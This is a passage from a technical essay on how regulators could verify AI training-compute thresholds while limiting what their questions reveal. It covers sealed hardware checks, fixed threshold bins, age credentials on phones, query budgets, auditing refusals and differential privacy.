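A chip feature called Confidential Computing could serve the same purpose. Both sides approve a program in advance, and the chip runs only that program on their encrypted data and signs the result. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions, noting that low-budget researchers have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading chip companies.

### How much a verdict can carry

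A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, and Baker and colleagues cite this limit as reassurance that a verifier can't use the verdict to extract secrets. The limit protects a model's weights very well. Llama's weights take up about 810 gigabytes, or 6.5 trillion bits, so even a million verdicts could reveal only a tiny fraction of them. But it protects a single number poorly, because seven verdicts on well-chosen thresholds are enough to locate Llama's training compute to within 3.7%, however well both sides have secured the verification site.

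Secret tests would make this leakage worse. Baker and colleagues consider letting the verifier hide its tests, because a developer that knew the questions in advance could prepare its model to pass them. But the developer then could not notice that the thresholds were converging on its figure and refuse the next one. Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could restrict what a test may do, for instance by letting it run the model but not read individual weights. The same program could block comparisons between the compute total and any number not on an agreed list.

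Combining the tests would also reduce leakage. If the verifier has ten conditions and the program reports only whether the model meets all of them, the answer leaks at most 1 bit on average, while ten separate answers could leak 10 bits. But a fail doesn't show which condition the model failed. When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier request clarification, start a focused investigation or demand more intrusive checks. An honest developer could therefore lose much of its privacy after a single false alarm.

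Sealed checks are also easy to repeat. Baker and colleagues note that the same equipment could run tests for any rule. This makes the equipment a better investment, but it also removes the cost that might have discouraged a verifier from asking again.

The verifier would also learn some information from outside the sealed cluster. Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare which large clusters they own, which they regard as less sensitive than how the clusters are used. A verifier who knew that a cluster had 16,400 H100s could calculate that, at 40% utilisation, it would need about 176 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The verifier could then predict, without a proof, that any shorter run on that cluster would be reported as "not above 10^26".

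### Checking the hardware instead

Scher and Thiergart describe a form of chip accounting in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the verifier repeats some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few chip-hours are unexplained to hide a forbidden training run. If the verifier can read the register, it can estimate the compute of every job on it. The operator could disclose less by keeping the register sealed and proving only that the unexplained hours are below a limit.

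The 2026 design in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* routes all traffic entering or leaving the data centre through a device belonging to the verifier, which records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier then picks an output at random, and the developer has to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has to carry hidden results of undeclared work. Either side can repeat the calculation inside an enclosure that the other controls, or the developer can give a zero-knowledge proof. The contents stay confidential, but the device could measure how much data leaves and when, which would roughly indicate sales for a company that sells access to its models.

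A restriction built into the hardware could make repeated questions unnecessary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses equipping AI chips with a processor that produces verifiable claims about what each chip has done and will do. If the chips couldn't take part in a run above 10^26 FLOP, a verifier wouldn't need monthly answers, and there would be no crossing date to observe. The developer would have to accept a device that could stop its work, and Baker and colleagues warn that a hostile party could abuse this power. Aarne and Petrie also call for a registry of relevant chips and data centres, from which the verifier would learn roughly how much compute each country or company had.

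Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler restriction that needs no access to the developer's code. Inspectors would check that chips were wired in small groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. Such groups could still generate text for users, but they couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would learn how many chips there were and how they were connected, but not how much compute any particular job had used.

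## Fixed thresholds and coarse bins

Hardware limits can spare a developer from answering questions, but most of the schemes described so far still depend on answers about a hidden number. The simplest way to limit what those answers reveal is to publish a short list of thresholds and answer questions only about those. The thresholds divide the possible values into bins, and Boreale and Pampaloni's work on indistinguishable secrets implies that an observer can never learn more than which bin holds the value.

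### Why more questions stop helping

Write the thresholds in increasing order as T₁, T₂, and so on up to T_{m−1}. They divide the possible values into m bins. Bin 1 holds everything up to T₁, bin 2 everything above T₁ and up to T₂, and bin m everything above the last threshold. If the hidden value C lies in bin b, then

the answer about T_i is "above" exactly when b > i.

The answer therefore depends on the bin and on nothing else about C. Now take two values in the same bin, and an observer who chooses each question in the light of the earlier answers:

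1. Before it has any answers, the observer asks the same opening question whichever of the two values is the true one.
2. Both values give the same answer, because they lie in the same bin.
3. The observer has now seen the same thing in either case, so it asks the same next question and gets the same reply.
4. This reasoning applies to every later question, so the two values produce identical transcripts.

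An inspector who asked about a finished run every day for ten years would learn only its bin. With m bins, the answers can leak at most log₂ m bits in total, or about 1.58 bits for three bins.

The answers only rule values out, so they also leave the relative odds of values within a bin unchanged. An observer who thought 4×10^25 FLOP twice as likely as 8×10^25 will still think so after any number of answers about the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. Coarse bins therefore don't make a good estimate that an observer already has any less precise.

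The argument holds only while C stays the same, because if C grows, crossing a threshold reveals its value on that date. The list of questions also must not depend on C. The argument covers only those questions, so separate answers about parameters or training data could still narrow down the compute.

### Adding, moving and dropping thresholds

Regulators change their lists of thresholds, and different regulators keep different lists. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability Measures of Information Flow* (Malacaria, 2011) describes any set of truthful answers as a partition of the possible values into blocks that the observer can't see inside. One partition refines another if each of its blocks lies within a block of the other. An observer with the answers from two partitions has their common refinement, whose blocks are all the overlaps between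 a block of one and a block of the other. For thresholds, this means marking both lists on the same line. Europe's threshold at 10^25 and California's at 10^26 give two bins each, and together they give three.

Malacaria proves that refining a partition never lowers an observer's chance of guessing the secret, under any prior and with any number of guesses. Adding a threshold therefore never reduces leakage. Moving a threshold may help some observers and hinder others, but only for runs attested under the new list alone. If a finished run was already attested under the old list, an observer has both sets of answers.

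The table starts from cuts at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which make three bins.

| Change | Bins for a run that answers before and after | Bins for a run that starts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add a cut at 3×10^25 | 4 | 4 |
| Move the cut at 10^25 to 3×10^25 | 4 | 3 |
| Drop the cut at 10^26 | 3 | 2 |
| A second regulator uses 3×10^25 and 10^26 | 4 | 4 |

For a finished run, moving a cut is the same as adding one, and dropping a cut changes nothing.

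Two lists of thresholds that nearly agree can reveal more about a training run than two that differ widely. If one country sets a threshold at 10^26 FLOP and another sets one at 1.2×10^26, the compute of a run that falls between them is known to within 20%. Different counting rules can have the same effect even when the thresholds match. If both countries use 10^26 FLOP but only one counts reinforcement learning, a model that is above the threshold only under that country's rule must have used at most 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and more than that in total.

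Each new threshold adds at most one bin, so ten regulators with three different thresholds each would create no more than 31 bins. Other kinds of questions, such as the earlier ones about binary digits, can multiply the number of bins.

Regulators could avoid most of this leakage by choosing their thresholds from a common list. If all ten chose from the same four thresholds, the combined answers could distinguish at most five bins.

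### The cost of one extra cut

Suppose a regime has cuts at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and an observer's prior spreads probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^24 to 10^27. Each of the three bins then has a probability of one third, and the answers leak 1.58 bits whichever bin holds the run. A new cut at 3×10^25 splits the middle bin into two parts, which hold 47.7% and 52.3% of its probability. The average extra leakage is

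1/3 × [ 0.477 × log₂(1/0.477) + 0.523 × log₂(1/0.523) ] ≈ 0.33 bits.

That average combines two groups of runs that the new cut affects very differently.

| Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Prior probability | Leakage with two cuts (bits) | Leakage with three cuts (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 33.3% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1 to 3 | 15.9% | 1.58 | 2.65 |
| 3 to 10 | 17.4% | 1.58 | 2.52 |
| above 10 | 33.3% | 1.58 | 1.58 |

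Developers outside the middle bin leak no information, and those inside it leak about one bit each. A company that trains models in the middle bin should therefore judge the proposal by its own row in the table.

A rival trying to guess the figure to within a factor of 1.1 has a 2.8% chance of success with no answers, 8.3% with answers for two fixed thresholds and 11% with answers for three. With these coarse bins, the rival would still be wrong about nine times out of ten, whereas five adaptive questions could have guaranteed it an estimate within a similar margin.

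The third cut improves guesses on average but not in every case. With two cuts, an observer who guessed the logarithmic midpoint of Llama 3.1 405B's bin would have said 3.2×10^25 FLOP, which is 17% too low. With the third cut, the observer would have said 5.5×10^25 FLOP, which is 44% too high. The third cut does reduce the largest possible error, from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 1.8.

### Choosing the cuts

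A threshold justifies its leakage only if someone will act on the answer. Suppose a regulator must do nothing about small runs, require notification of medium ones and inspect large ones. To act correctly every time, the regulator needs a scheme that separates values calling for different actions. The scheme's partition must therefore refine the one that groups values by action, so by Malacaria's result, grouping by action leaks the least of all the schemes that work. If the action is public, as a listing or an inspection may be, observers learn the bin from the action, and the attestation reveals nothing further.

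The 3×10^25 FLOP threshold currently fails this test because none of the European or American rules described earlier imposes a duty at that level. A regulator might still want the threshold for statistics, but could get those from a confidential survey that reported only totals.

Decisions rarely dictate a threshold exactly. When there is some freedom in placing thresholds, spacing them evenly on a logarithmic scale gives every developer the same protection in proportion to its run. If the top of each bin is R times the bottom, a guess at the logarithmic midpoint can be wrong by a factor of up to √R. Three logarithmic bins between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP have R = 10. Three linear bins over the same range would have cuts at 3.34×10^26 and 6.67×10^26 FLOP. A run in the top bin would be known to within 50%, but the bottom bin would span a factor of 334 and include nearly all the models that the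 law now distinguishes.

Regulators should fix thresholds before they know developers' confidential values. If officials read a developer's confidential figure of 3.8×10^25 FLOP and then proposed a threshold of 3.5×10^25, the proposal would hint at that figure. Developers can also reveal information about themselves. If a company lobbies to raise a planned threshold from 3×10^25 to 4×10^25 FLOP, observers may guess that its next training run will fall between the two.

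Thresholds also go out of date, so a regime needs a rule for revising them. If the regulator publishes the rule in advance and follows a fixed timetable, a revision reveals nothing about any one company. Large steps reveal less than small ones. Suppose a regulator raised its threshold by half each year, starting at 10^25 FLOP, and asked again about the same finished run of 4×10^25. The threshold would pass through 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4×10^25 and reach 5.1×10^25 in the fifth report, when the answer would change to "not above". The regulator would have unintentionally narrowed the run's size to between 3.4 and 5.1×10^25 FLOP.

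Moving a cut from one power of ten to the next avoids this, because the new cut is often already on somebody's list. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the cut would need to move up tenfold about every 17 months. But growth alone is a poor guide. If better methods let smaller runs produce dangerous models, a regulator may need to lower the threshold, and a rule that only raises it would be wrong. Whether the threshold rises or falls, the regulator can limit the leakage by applying the new cut only to runs that start after it takes effect.

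### Staying just below the line

A bin hides a value only if the observer has no reason to favour one part of it, and a threshold with heavy duties attached can give the observer a reason, because developers may shrink runs to stay below it. In the bin from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, 4.6% of runs would lie between 9 and 10×10^25 if developers ignored the upper threshold and runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If developers instead shrank half of the runs that would have used between 1 and 2×10^26 FLOP to fit just under the threshold, that share would rise to 17%.

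A developer that visibly avoids the threshold reveals much more. It might publicly promise to stay below 10^26 FLOP, stop a run early while its chips stand idle, or split one large project into two runs. An observer who concludes that the developer aimed for the top tenth of the bin learns 4.4 bits beyond what the attestation leaked. If a developer paid no attention to the threshold, its run of 9.5×10^25 FLOP would be no more exposed than any other in the bin. The partition argument still holds in both cases, since the extra information comes from the developer's behaviour and not from its answers.

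The developer could make the size of its training run harder to infer by stopping further below the threshold and varying the gap. If it picked a size at random between 5×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, evenly on the logarithmic scale, an observer who knew its method could narrow the size only to a range spanning a factor of two, instead of 11%. But the average run would then use about a quarter less compute than one just under the threshold, and a company in a race would probably refuse to give up that much.

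Regulators can weaken the motive to stay just below a threshold by spreading duties over several thresholds, so that avoiding any one of them is worth little effort. The added thresholds create more bins, which increases leakage. Where avoidance is common, a few more thresholds with lighter duties could still leak less than a single threshold that everyone stays just below.

### Age checks on phones

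Governments have built fixed thresholds into digital identity documents, where the hidden value is a person's age. ISO/IEC's *Personal identification* (2020), a draft of the international standard for driving licences on phones, defines statements of the form "age over NN", with NN from 00 to 99. The licensing authority chooses which statements to include and signs each one. The phone doesn't calculate new ones from the date of birth.

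A reader, meaning the device or website that checks the licence, can ask about any age, but the phone can reply only with a statement that the authority put on the licence. A reader therefore cannot add a threshold by asking about it. If the exact age is missing, the phone looks for the nearest true statement above it. Suppose a licence covers 18, 21 and 65, and a shop asks whether the customer is over 19. A 30-year-old's phone sends "over 21: true". A 20-year-old's phone has no true statement to send, and a reader that knows the list can infer from the missing answer that the customer is under 21, unless the customer declined to share it.

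The draft's clause on age sets no limit on how many ages a reader may request, but the finished standard might, because ISO and IEC warn that drafts may change. ISO/IEC's *Personal identification* (2021) retains the clause under the same title, and a second edition, now in draft, will replace the 2021 edition. An authority would be unwise to rely on a cap without checking the edition its readers follow, but a short list protects people whether or not a cap exists.

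The lists vary greatly in length. *Mobile driving licence*, the guidance for businesses that will use the UK government's GOV.UK Wallet, lists only 18, 21 and 25. *Implementing age verification with Danish Digital Identity Wallet (DKTB)* (2025), an early draft from the Danish Agency for Digital Government, lists 13, 15, 16 and 18 and allows for more. The *Mobile Driver's License (mDL) Implementation Guidelines* (2026) from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents licensing officials in the United States and Canada, require statements for the ages that businesses commonly ask about. They also recommend adding a statement for every age in a range that covers most licence holders, and give 16 to 85 as an example.

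| List | Ages | Bins | Narrowest bin | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK wallet | 18, 21, 25 | 4 | 3 years | 2.0 |
| Danish draft | 13, 15, 16, 18 | 5 | 1 year | 2.3 |
| North American example, required | 18, 21, 65 | 4 | 3 years | 2.0 |
| North American example, recommended | every age from 16 to 85 | 71 | 1 year | 6.1 |

A reader that could ask for all 70 recommended statements would learn the exact age in years of anyone from 16 to 84. Two statements would often be enough, because the standard also lets a reader request the holder's photograph. A reader that estimated an age of 25 from the photograph could confirm it with "over 25: true" and "over 26: false".

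AAMVA still has a reasonable case for the long list. The 20-year-old who couldn't answer a question about 19 might have to show a date of birth instead, whereas a licence with every age could send only "over 19: true". The long list reduces what a person gives away to a reader that needs to check an unusual age, but increases what a reader could collect by asking for more than it needs. It also adds little to what the licence holds, since the guidelines already require an entry for the exact age in years. The holder's protection comes from the app, which must show what the reader has requested and let the holder refuse any part of it. A request for an exact age is easy to recognise, but fewer people would notice that two harmless-looking thresholds can reveal the same information.

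Even a short list of thresholds can reveal someone's exact age. In the Danish draft, the cuts at 15 and 16 leave a bin only one year wide, so someone who is over 15 but not over 16 must be 15. A single answer may be enough to reveal this. When a user shows a code to a shop, the app displays "over 18" by default if that is true, and otherwise the highest limit the user has reached. A shop that knows this and sees "over 15" can infer that the customer is 15, unless the customer deliberately chose the lower limit. A default that showed only the age the shop needed would avoid the problem.

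Coarse facts with different boundaries can also reveal more when combined. AAMVA encourages authorities to include the year of birth so that a holder can share it instead of the full date. On 15 July 2026, someone aged 25 was born between 16 July 2000 and 15 July 2001. Adding that the year of birth was 2001 narrows the range to between 1 January and 15 July 2001. Each fact alone leaves a range of a year, but together they leave about six and a half months.

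The North American licence has an optional entry that gives weight as one of ten ranges, such as 71 to 86 kilograms, and asking again returns the same range. A developer could similarly prove once which compute bin its run falls in, instead of answering separate questions about each bin edge.

### Hiding in a crowd

An observer can work out the common refinement only if they know that two answers concern the same secret. The Danish Agency for Digital Government plans to issue each user many age attestations and have the app use each one only once, so that websites can't tell from comparing records whether they served the same person. Suppose a 17-year-old proves to one website that they are over 16 and tells another that they are not over 18. If the websites could link the answers, they would know that the user was 16 or 17. Without the link, each website would know only the wider bin given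 by its own answer.

Unlinkable credentials also stop a website from learning a person's birthday by watching for the day their answer changes. This matters particularly in the Danish design, where a wide range of websites could ask for an age because they don't have to register first.

Zero-knowledge proofs alone don't protect against combined answers. *ANNEX B*, part of the European Union's plans for age verification, describes a proof that a user has reached a required age without disclosing their exact age. A website that recognised a returning customer from an account name could still combine two such proofs.

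Unlinkability works for wallets because a website sees many customers and usually doesn't need to know who they are. A regulator needs to know which company made an attestation, or it can't enforce anything. It could publish the answers without the names, but with only a handful of developers, this provides little anonymity. Suppose five companies each attest whether they are above 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator publishes three answers of "above" and two of "not above". There are ten ways to match the answers to the companies. A rival who already knows that two particular companies are above the threshold can narrow these to three. If all five answers are "above", anyone who knows which companies took part knows each company's answer.

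The date of an anonymous attestation further narrows the set of developers who could have made it. If it appears in the same week as a new model, most readers will guess whose it is, and the power use of a large site or an order for chips may confirm that guess. Using a new credential for every answer doesn't protect a developer with one large run in progress, because everyone knows which run the answers concern.

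## Query limits, refusals and added noise

A developer whose runs are easy to recognise can't rely on anonymity, but it can limit how many questions it answers. If it answers at most k yes-or-no questions about a finished run, the earlier count of answer patterns implies that its answers leak at most k bits and multiply the observer's chance of a correct guess by at most 2^k, whatever strategy the observer follows.

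A developer can use this limit to set a budget. If the observer's chance is V before any answers, and the developer wants to keep it at or below t, the budget has to satisfy

k ≤ log₂(t / V).

The rival that wants to know training compute to within 10% starts with a 3.9% chance of guessing correctly among the 128 ranges used earlier. The developer can give at most two answers if that chance is to stay at or below 20%, since log₂(0.2 / 0.039) ≈ 2.4.

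### What a count leaves out

A limit on the number of questions counts them all equally, however much their answers leak. Seven well-placed questions located Llama's training compute to within 4%, while seven questions about a single threshold would leak at most 1 bit, yet both series would use up a limit of seven. The developer can avoid some of this waste by not counting questions whose answers follow from earlier ones. It could also set the limit in bits and deduct each answer's dynamic leakage, which totals 5.1 bits for the five round-number questions about Llama. But the deduction would then depend on the answer, so refusing a question because the true answer would exceed what remained of the limit would hint at that answer.

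The query budget has to cover the whole period in which the information must stay secret. Three answers a year about the same finished run add up to nine in three years, which is more than enough to single out one of 128 ranges.

A query limit also has to cover everyone who might share answers. A developer that allowed ten verifiers three questions each would give thirty answers, when seven are enough if the verifiers cooperate. The developer receives every question about its own run, so it can keep one ledger for all of them. It can't observe what verifiers tell each other, so it is safest to assume they share everything. Answers about parameters or training data belong in the same ledger, since they also narrow down the compute.

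A shared ledger creates a conflict between the verifiers, because one that asks early can use up the budget and leave the others without answers. The developer could prevent this by reserving answers for the legal thresholds. With a budget of four answers, for example, it could reserve one for 10^25 FLOP and one for 10^26, and leave two for other questions.

### Tracking what an observer could believe

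Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, replace the count with an estimate of what the observer now knows. Software belonging to the secret's owner keeps a probability distribution for each party that asks questions, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every answer. Before answering a new question, it works out what the party would believe after each possible answer. With a limit t on certainty, the software answers only if

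max over y of [ maxₓ p(x | y) ] ≤ t.

The inner maximum is the Bayes vulnerability after answer y. The outer maximum is the value for the most revealing answer, whereas the usual measures average over all answers. The owner can set separate limits for separate facts, such as 1/5 for a birth date alone and 1/100 for a birth date, postcode and gender together.

*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cake shop that wants to send a coupon to customers whose birthday falls in the coming week. The shop knows only that a customer was born in one of 37 years, and considers every date equally likely. On day 260 it asks whether the birthday falls on days 260 to 266, and the answer is no. The next day it asks about days 261 to 267. Another "no" would reveal very little, but a "yes" would show that the birthday is on day 267, because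 the first answer ruled out the other six. The shop would then have to guess only the year, with a 1/37 chance of being right. If the customer's limit on that chance is below 1/37, the software has to refuse the question, even if the true answer is no.

If the limit were 1/100, the shop could ask again after a short wait. On day 262 a "yes" would leave two days in each of 37 years, or 74 dates, which is too few. On day 263 a "yes" would leave 111 dates, so the software would answer.

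The limit applies to how certain the observer ends up, not to how much it learns from one answer. In the compute example, the rival's chance of success is 5/n when n ranges remain, so a limit of 20% means that at least 25 ranges must remain after either answer. A verifier that halves the 128 ranges each time gets only two answers, because they leave 32 ranges and another cut would leave 16 or fewer on one side. A verifier that cuts 25 ranges at a time off the top could get four answers, if each is "not above", and would finish with 28 ranges. Repeated questions don't count against the limit because they rule out no more ranges. Whatever the verifier asks, the highest compute value still possible is at least 2.4 times the lowest.

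Calderón Trilla and colleagues prove that an observer's chance of guessing the secret never exceeds the limit at any stage. The proof assumes that the software's starting estimate covers what the observer believes and that the observer learns nothing from other sources. Neither is safe to assume about a rival AI company. Suppose a chip supplier accidentally reveals enough to tell a rival that the value lies in one of 30 ranges centred on 10^26 FLOP. An answer about 10^26 would leave the rival with 15 ranges and a 33% chance, while the developer's software, which started from 128 ranges, would calculate a 7.8% chance. The developer can reduce this risk by tracking several possible starting beliefs and answering only if the question passes under all of them, but the software would refuse more often.

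Tracking all verifiers as one observer isn't always cautious either, because an answer can make an observer less confident. In the earlier example, a proof that the run used more than 10^26 FLOP cut an observer's confidence from 7/8 to 1/2, but a verifier that hadn't seen the proof would still be at 7/8. Mardziel and colleagues suggest keeping one record for the group and one for each member, and refusing a question if it fails the check on either kind of record.

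### Questions that involve several secrets

For thresholds on a single number, the software only has to store the two ends of a range. The calculation becomes hard when one question depends on several hidden numbers. *What's the Over/Under?* (Sweet, Calderón Trilla and colleagues, 2018) studies a case in which a coordinator has to find ships to evacuate people from an island after a disaster. The ships belong to different nations, which want to keep the ships' positions and capacities private. The coordinator therefore asks whether each ship is both near the island and able to carry at least a given number of people, and adjusts that number by binary search until the ships it has found can carry everyone.

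To check such questions, the software has to track which combinations of values remain possible. Suppose a ship must be within four units of either of two points, measured along the grid. The possible positions form two overlapping diamonds. Software that stores shapes with sloping sides can represent them exactly, but it is slow. Software that stores only rectangular boxes is fast, but the box around the diamonds holds 135 positions, many of them impossible. With boxes alone, the software calculates an upper limit of 3.6% on the chance of guessing the position, whereas the exact figure is 2.6%.

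Sweet and colleagues start with the box and then improve the estimate in two ways:

- Sampling picks random positions in the box and checks whether they fit the answer. Of 1,000 tries, 570 fit, so with 90% confidence between 72 and 81 of the 135 positions are possible. This lowers the limit to 2.8%.
- Concolic execution takes one position that fits, records every condition it met while the software evaluated the question, and counts all the positions that meet the same conditions. Those positions are certainly possible. In the example this lowers the limit to 3.2%, and combining it with sampling gives 2.7%.

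In a simulated evacuation with three ships, the coordinator needed seven pairs of questions. The table shows how long each method took and its limit on the chance of guessing all nine hidden numbers (two coordinates and a capacity for each ship).

| Method | Time | Limit on the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact shapes | stopped after 5 minutes | none |
| Boxes alone | 0.5 seconds | 1 |
| Boxes with sampling | 1.5 seconds | 2.0×10^−24 |
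| Boxes with concolic execution | 16.7 seconds | 2.0×10^−24 |
| Boxes with both | 17.5 seconds | 1.0×10^−24 |

Boxes alone gave a limit of 1, which rules nothing out. Adding sampling produced useful limits in a second and a half on an ordinary laptop. Sampling leaves a small risk of underestimating the leak, which Sweet and colleagues kept low by using 99.9% confidence in their experiments. The tiny limits apply only to guessing all nine numbers exactly. They don't show how closely the coordinator could estimate one ship's capacity, which might be all a rival navy wanted.

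A developer could use such software to track answers about parameters, tokens and compute together. Sweet and colleagues' query language can add hidden numbers but not multiply two of them, so the developer would enter the logarithms of these quantities, which turn the 6ND formula into a sum. *Anosy* (2022) describes a later system that uses a proof tool to check that its estimates of an observer's knowledge are correct.

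### Refusals that give the answer away

Suppose an observer knows that a run used a whole number of units between 1 and 8, where a unit is 10^25 FLOP. The developer's policy is to refuse any question whose true answer would reveal the exact figure. The observer asks whether the run used more than 7 units. If it used 7 or fewer, the developer can say no, because that leaves seven possibilities. If it used 8, saying yes would reveal the figure, so the developer refuses. But the developer would refuse only in that case, so the observer can infer from the refusal that the figure is 8.

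The same thing would happen at the cake shop if the software based its refusals only on the true answer. On the second day it would refuse only for customers born on day 267, so each refusal would reveal that customer's birthday.

Database researchers found this problem in systems that hold many people's records and answer questions about totals. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* include an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three hidden numbers and refuses any query whose answer would reveal one of them. It discloses that they add up to 15, then refuses to give the largest. Given the total, the largest would reveal a particular number only if all three were equal, so anyone who sees the refusal can infer that each is 5.

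In the other example, the numbers are between 0 and 100, and the database refuses any question whose answer would locate one of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so both must be between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. It then reveals that the second and third add up to 50, which on its own doesn't locate either number to within 1. But combined with the refusal, this sum rules out a second number near 100, so the first two must be between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50.

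*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) sets out a remedy in which the system decides whether to refuse based only on the new question and past questions and answers, without consulting the secret. Anyone with the transcript could make the same decision, so a refusal reveals nothing they couldn't have worked out alone. The simulator in a zero-knowledge proof relies on the same reasoning. In the example with eight possible values, every developer has to refuse the question about 7 units, because one of the two possible answers would be too revealing. The rule of Mardziel and colleagues already works this way, since it checks the most revealing possible answer rather than the true one.

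For thresholds the rule can be very simple. Let L and U be the ends of the range that past answers have established, and let R be the smallest ratio between top and bottom that the developer will accept. It answers a question about a threshold T inside the range only if

T / L ≥ R and U / T ≥ R.

With R = 2 and a starting range of 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, Meta would have answered the first two round-number questions about Llama, at 10^26 and 5×10^25. It would have refused those at 3×10^25, 4×10^25 and 3.5×10^25, because after a "not above" at 5×10^25, an "above" at any of them would leave too narrow a range. The observer would know only that the figure was between 10^25 and 5×10^25, instead of between 3.5×10^25 and 4×10^25. The observer could still ask about 2.5×10^25, which would narrow the range to between 2.5×10^25 and 5×10^25, but Meta would refuse any further question within that range.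 This rule doesn't require the developer to guess what the observer believes, but how well it works depends on the starting range.

The result resembles a set of coarse bins, except that the verifiers choose the edges, and a careless choice can block an important question later. If someone asks about 7×10^25 FLOP out of curiosity and the answer is "above", the developer has to refuse a later question about 10^26, because a "not above" would leave a range only 43% wide. An answer of "not above" to the first question would already settle the second, so the refusals would protect only developers above 7×10^25 FLOP, the ones a regulator most needs to ask about. As with a budget, the solution is to answer questions about the legally important thresholds first.

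Some questions can never pass a strict rule of this kind. Shmatikov points out that when several yes-or-no values are added together, some possible sum always reveals all of them. For example, if two values sum to 2, both are yes. A strict rule would likewise forbid a regulator from publishing how many of five developers had passed 10^26 FLOP, even if the count was three, because a count of zero or five would reveal every developer's status.

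*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes instead that the system work out what each refusal discloses and account for it when judging later questions. This could permit more answers, but it would not protect the figure in the example with eight values, because the first refusal already reveals it.

### Answers that are sometimes false

A developer can also answer every question but make some of the answers false at random. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for databases about many people, measures how much protection this gives. For a single developer's answer, the definition is that for any two possible values x and x′ and any answer y,

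P(y | x) ≤ e^ε · P(y | x′).

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one answer can change an observer's odds between two possible values. At ε = 1, the odds can change by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, whatever the observer believed beforehand. A truthful threshold answer doesn't meet this limit for any ε, because it has probability 1 for values on one side of the threshold and 0 for values on the other.

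Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner invented in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects, does satisfy it. The developer gives the true answer with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the false one otherwise.

| ε | Share of answers that are false | Largest change in the observer's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 4.7% | 20 times |
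| 5 | 0.7% | 148 times |

An error rate of 27% makes a compliance check almost worthless. Suppose 20 developers each answer one question about a threshold at ε = 1, and two of them are above it. On average, the regulator would receive about five false reports of "above" and 1.5 true ones. It would investigate about five innocent companies and still miss at least one of the two offenders about half the time.

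Randomised response works much better for statistics about large groups, because an analyst who knows the error rate can correct for it. With 10,000 respondents, the estimated share above the threshold would typically be off by about one percentage point. With 20 developers, it would be off by 21 points, or about four developers, so the method is of little use even for counting how many are above the threshold.

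The developer must also generate its noise honestly, or it could answer "not above" every time and attribute any false answers to the noise. One solution is for both sides to generate the randomness jointly. The developer commits to a random number, the verifier sends one of its own, and the two numbers combined determine whether the developer gives the true answer or the false one. The developer then proves in zero knowledge that it followed the result. This prevents the developer from choosing the result and the verifier from seeing it.

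A developer might exploit noise even when it is added honestly. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor that publishes several noisy statistics and a developer that adapts to them. The auditor must divide its privacy budget and follow-up checks among the statistics. The paper constructs a case in which giving the most attention to the statistics linked to the greatest harm isn't the best choice. The results are mainly mathematical, with only a preliminary test on synthetic data.

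Adding noise to enforcement decisions has a similar drawback. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an auditor that wants to act on tips without letting the audited organisation work out that someone reported it. They prove that an auditor using randomised response to choose whom to audit can do only slightly better than one choosing at random. The margin can't exceed their privacy parameter, δ, however long the auditor continues.

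### The cost of many noisy answers

If a developer answers k questions with fresh noise, and each answer has parameter ε, the whole series has a parameter of at most k·ε. This composition rule holds because each answer can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε. Seven answers at ε = 1 can change the odds by a factor of up to e^7, or about 1,100. To keep the total at 1, the developer would have to use ε = 1/7 for each answer, and each would then have a 46% chance of being false.

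The rule acts as another budget, measured in ε instead of the number of answers. Unlike belief tracking, it doesn't require an estimate of what the observer already knows, but it doesn't limit how certain the observer can become. A rival that was 90% sure of one of two values could become 96% sure after a single answer at ε = 1. Calderón Trilla and colleagues object that ε has no clear connection to harm, and that attempts to establish one rely on assumptions as doubtful as those about an observer's knowledge.

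The sparse vector technique lowers the cost for a series of threshold questions in which most answers are "not above". It works as follows:

1. Add noise to the threshold once, and keep the result secret.
2. For each question, add fresh noise to the hidden value and compare it with the noisy threshold.
3. Report "not above" or "above", and stop after the first "above".

The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability density at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is the average size of the noise. To disguise differences of up to Δ in the hidden value, the standard version sets b to 2Δ/ε for the noise added to the threshold and 4Δ/ε for the noise added to the value. The whole series then has parameter ε, however many times the answer is "not above".

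To see why, suppose the hidden value had been higher by up to Δ on each occasion. If the noise on the threshold had also been higher by Δ, every "not above" answer would have stayed the same. That single change in the noise alters the probability of the answers by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), however many "not above" answers there were. Keeping the final "above" answer the same may require changing the noise for that question by up to 2Δ, which alters the probability by at most another factor of e^(ε/2). Multiplied together, the two factors are at most e^ε.

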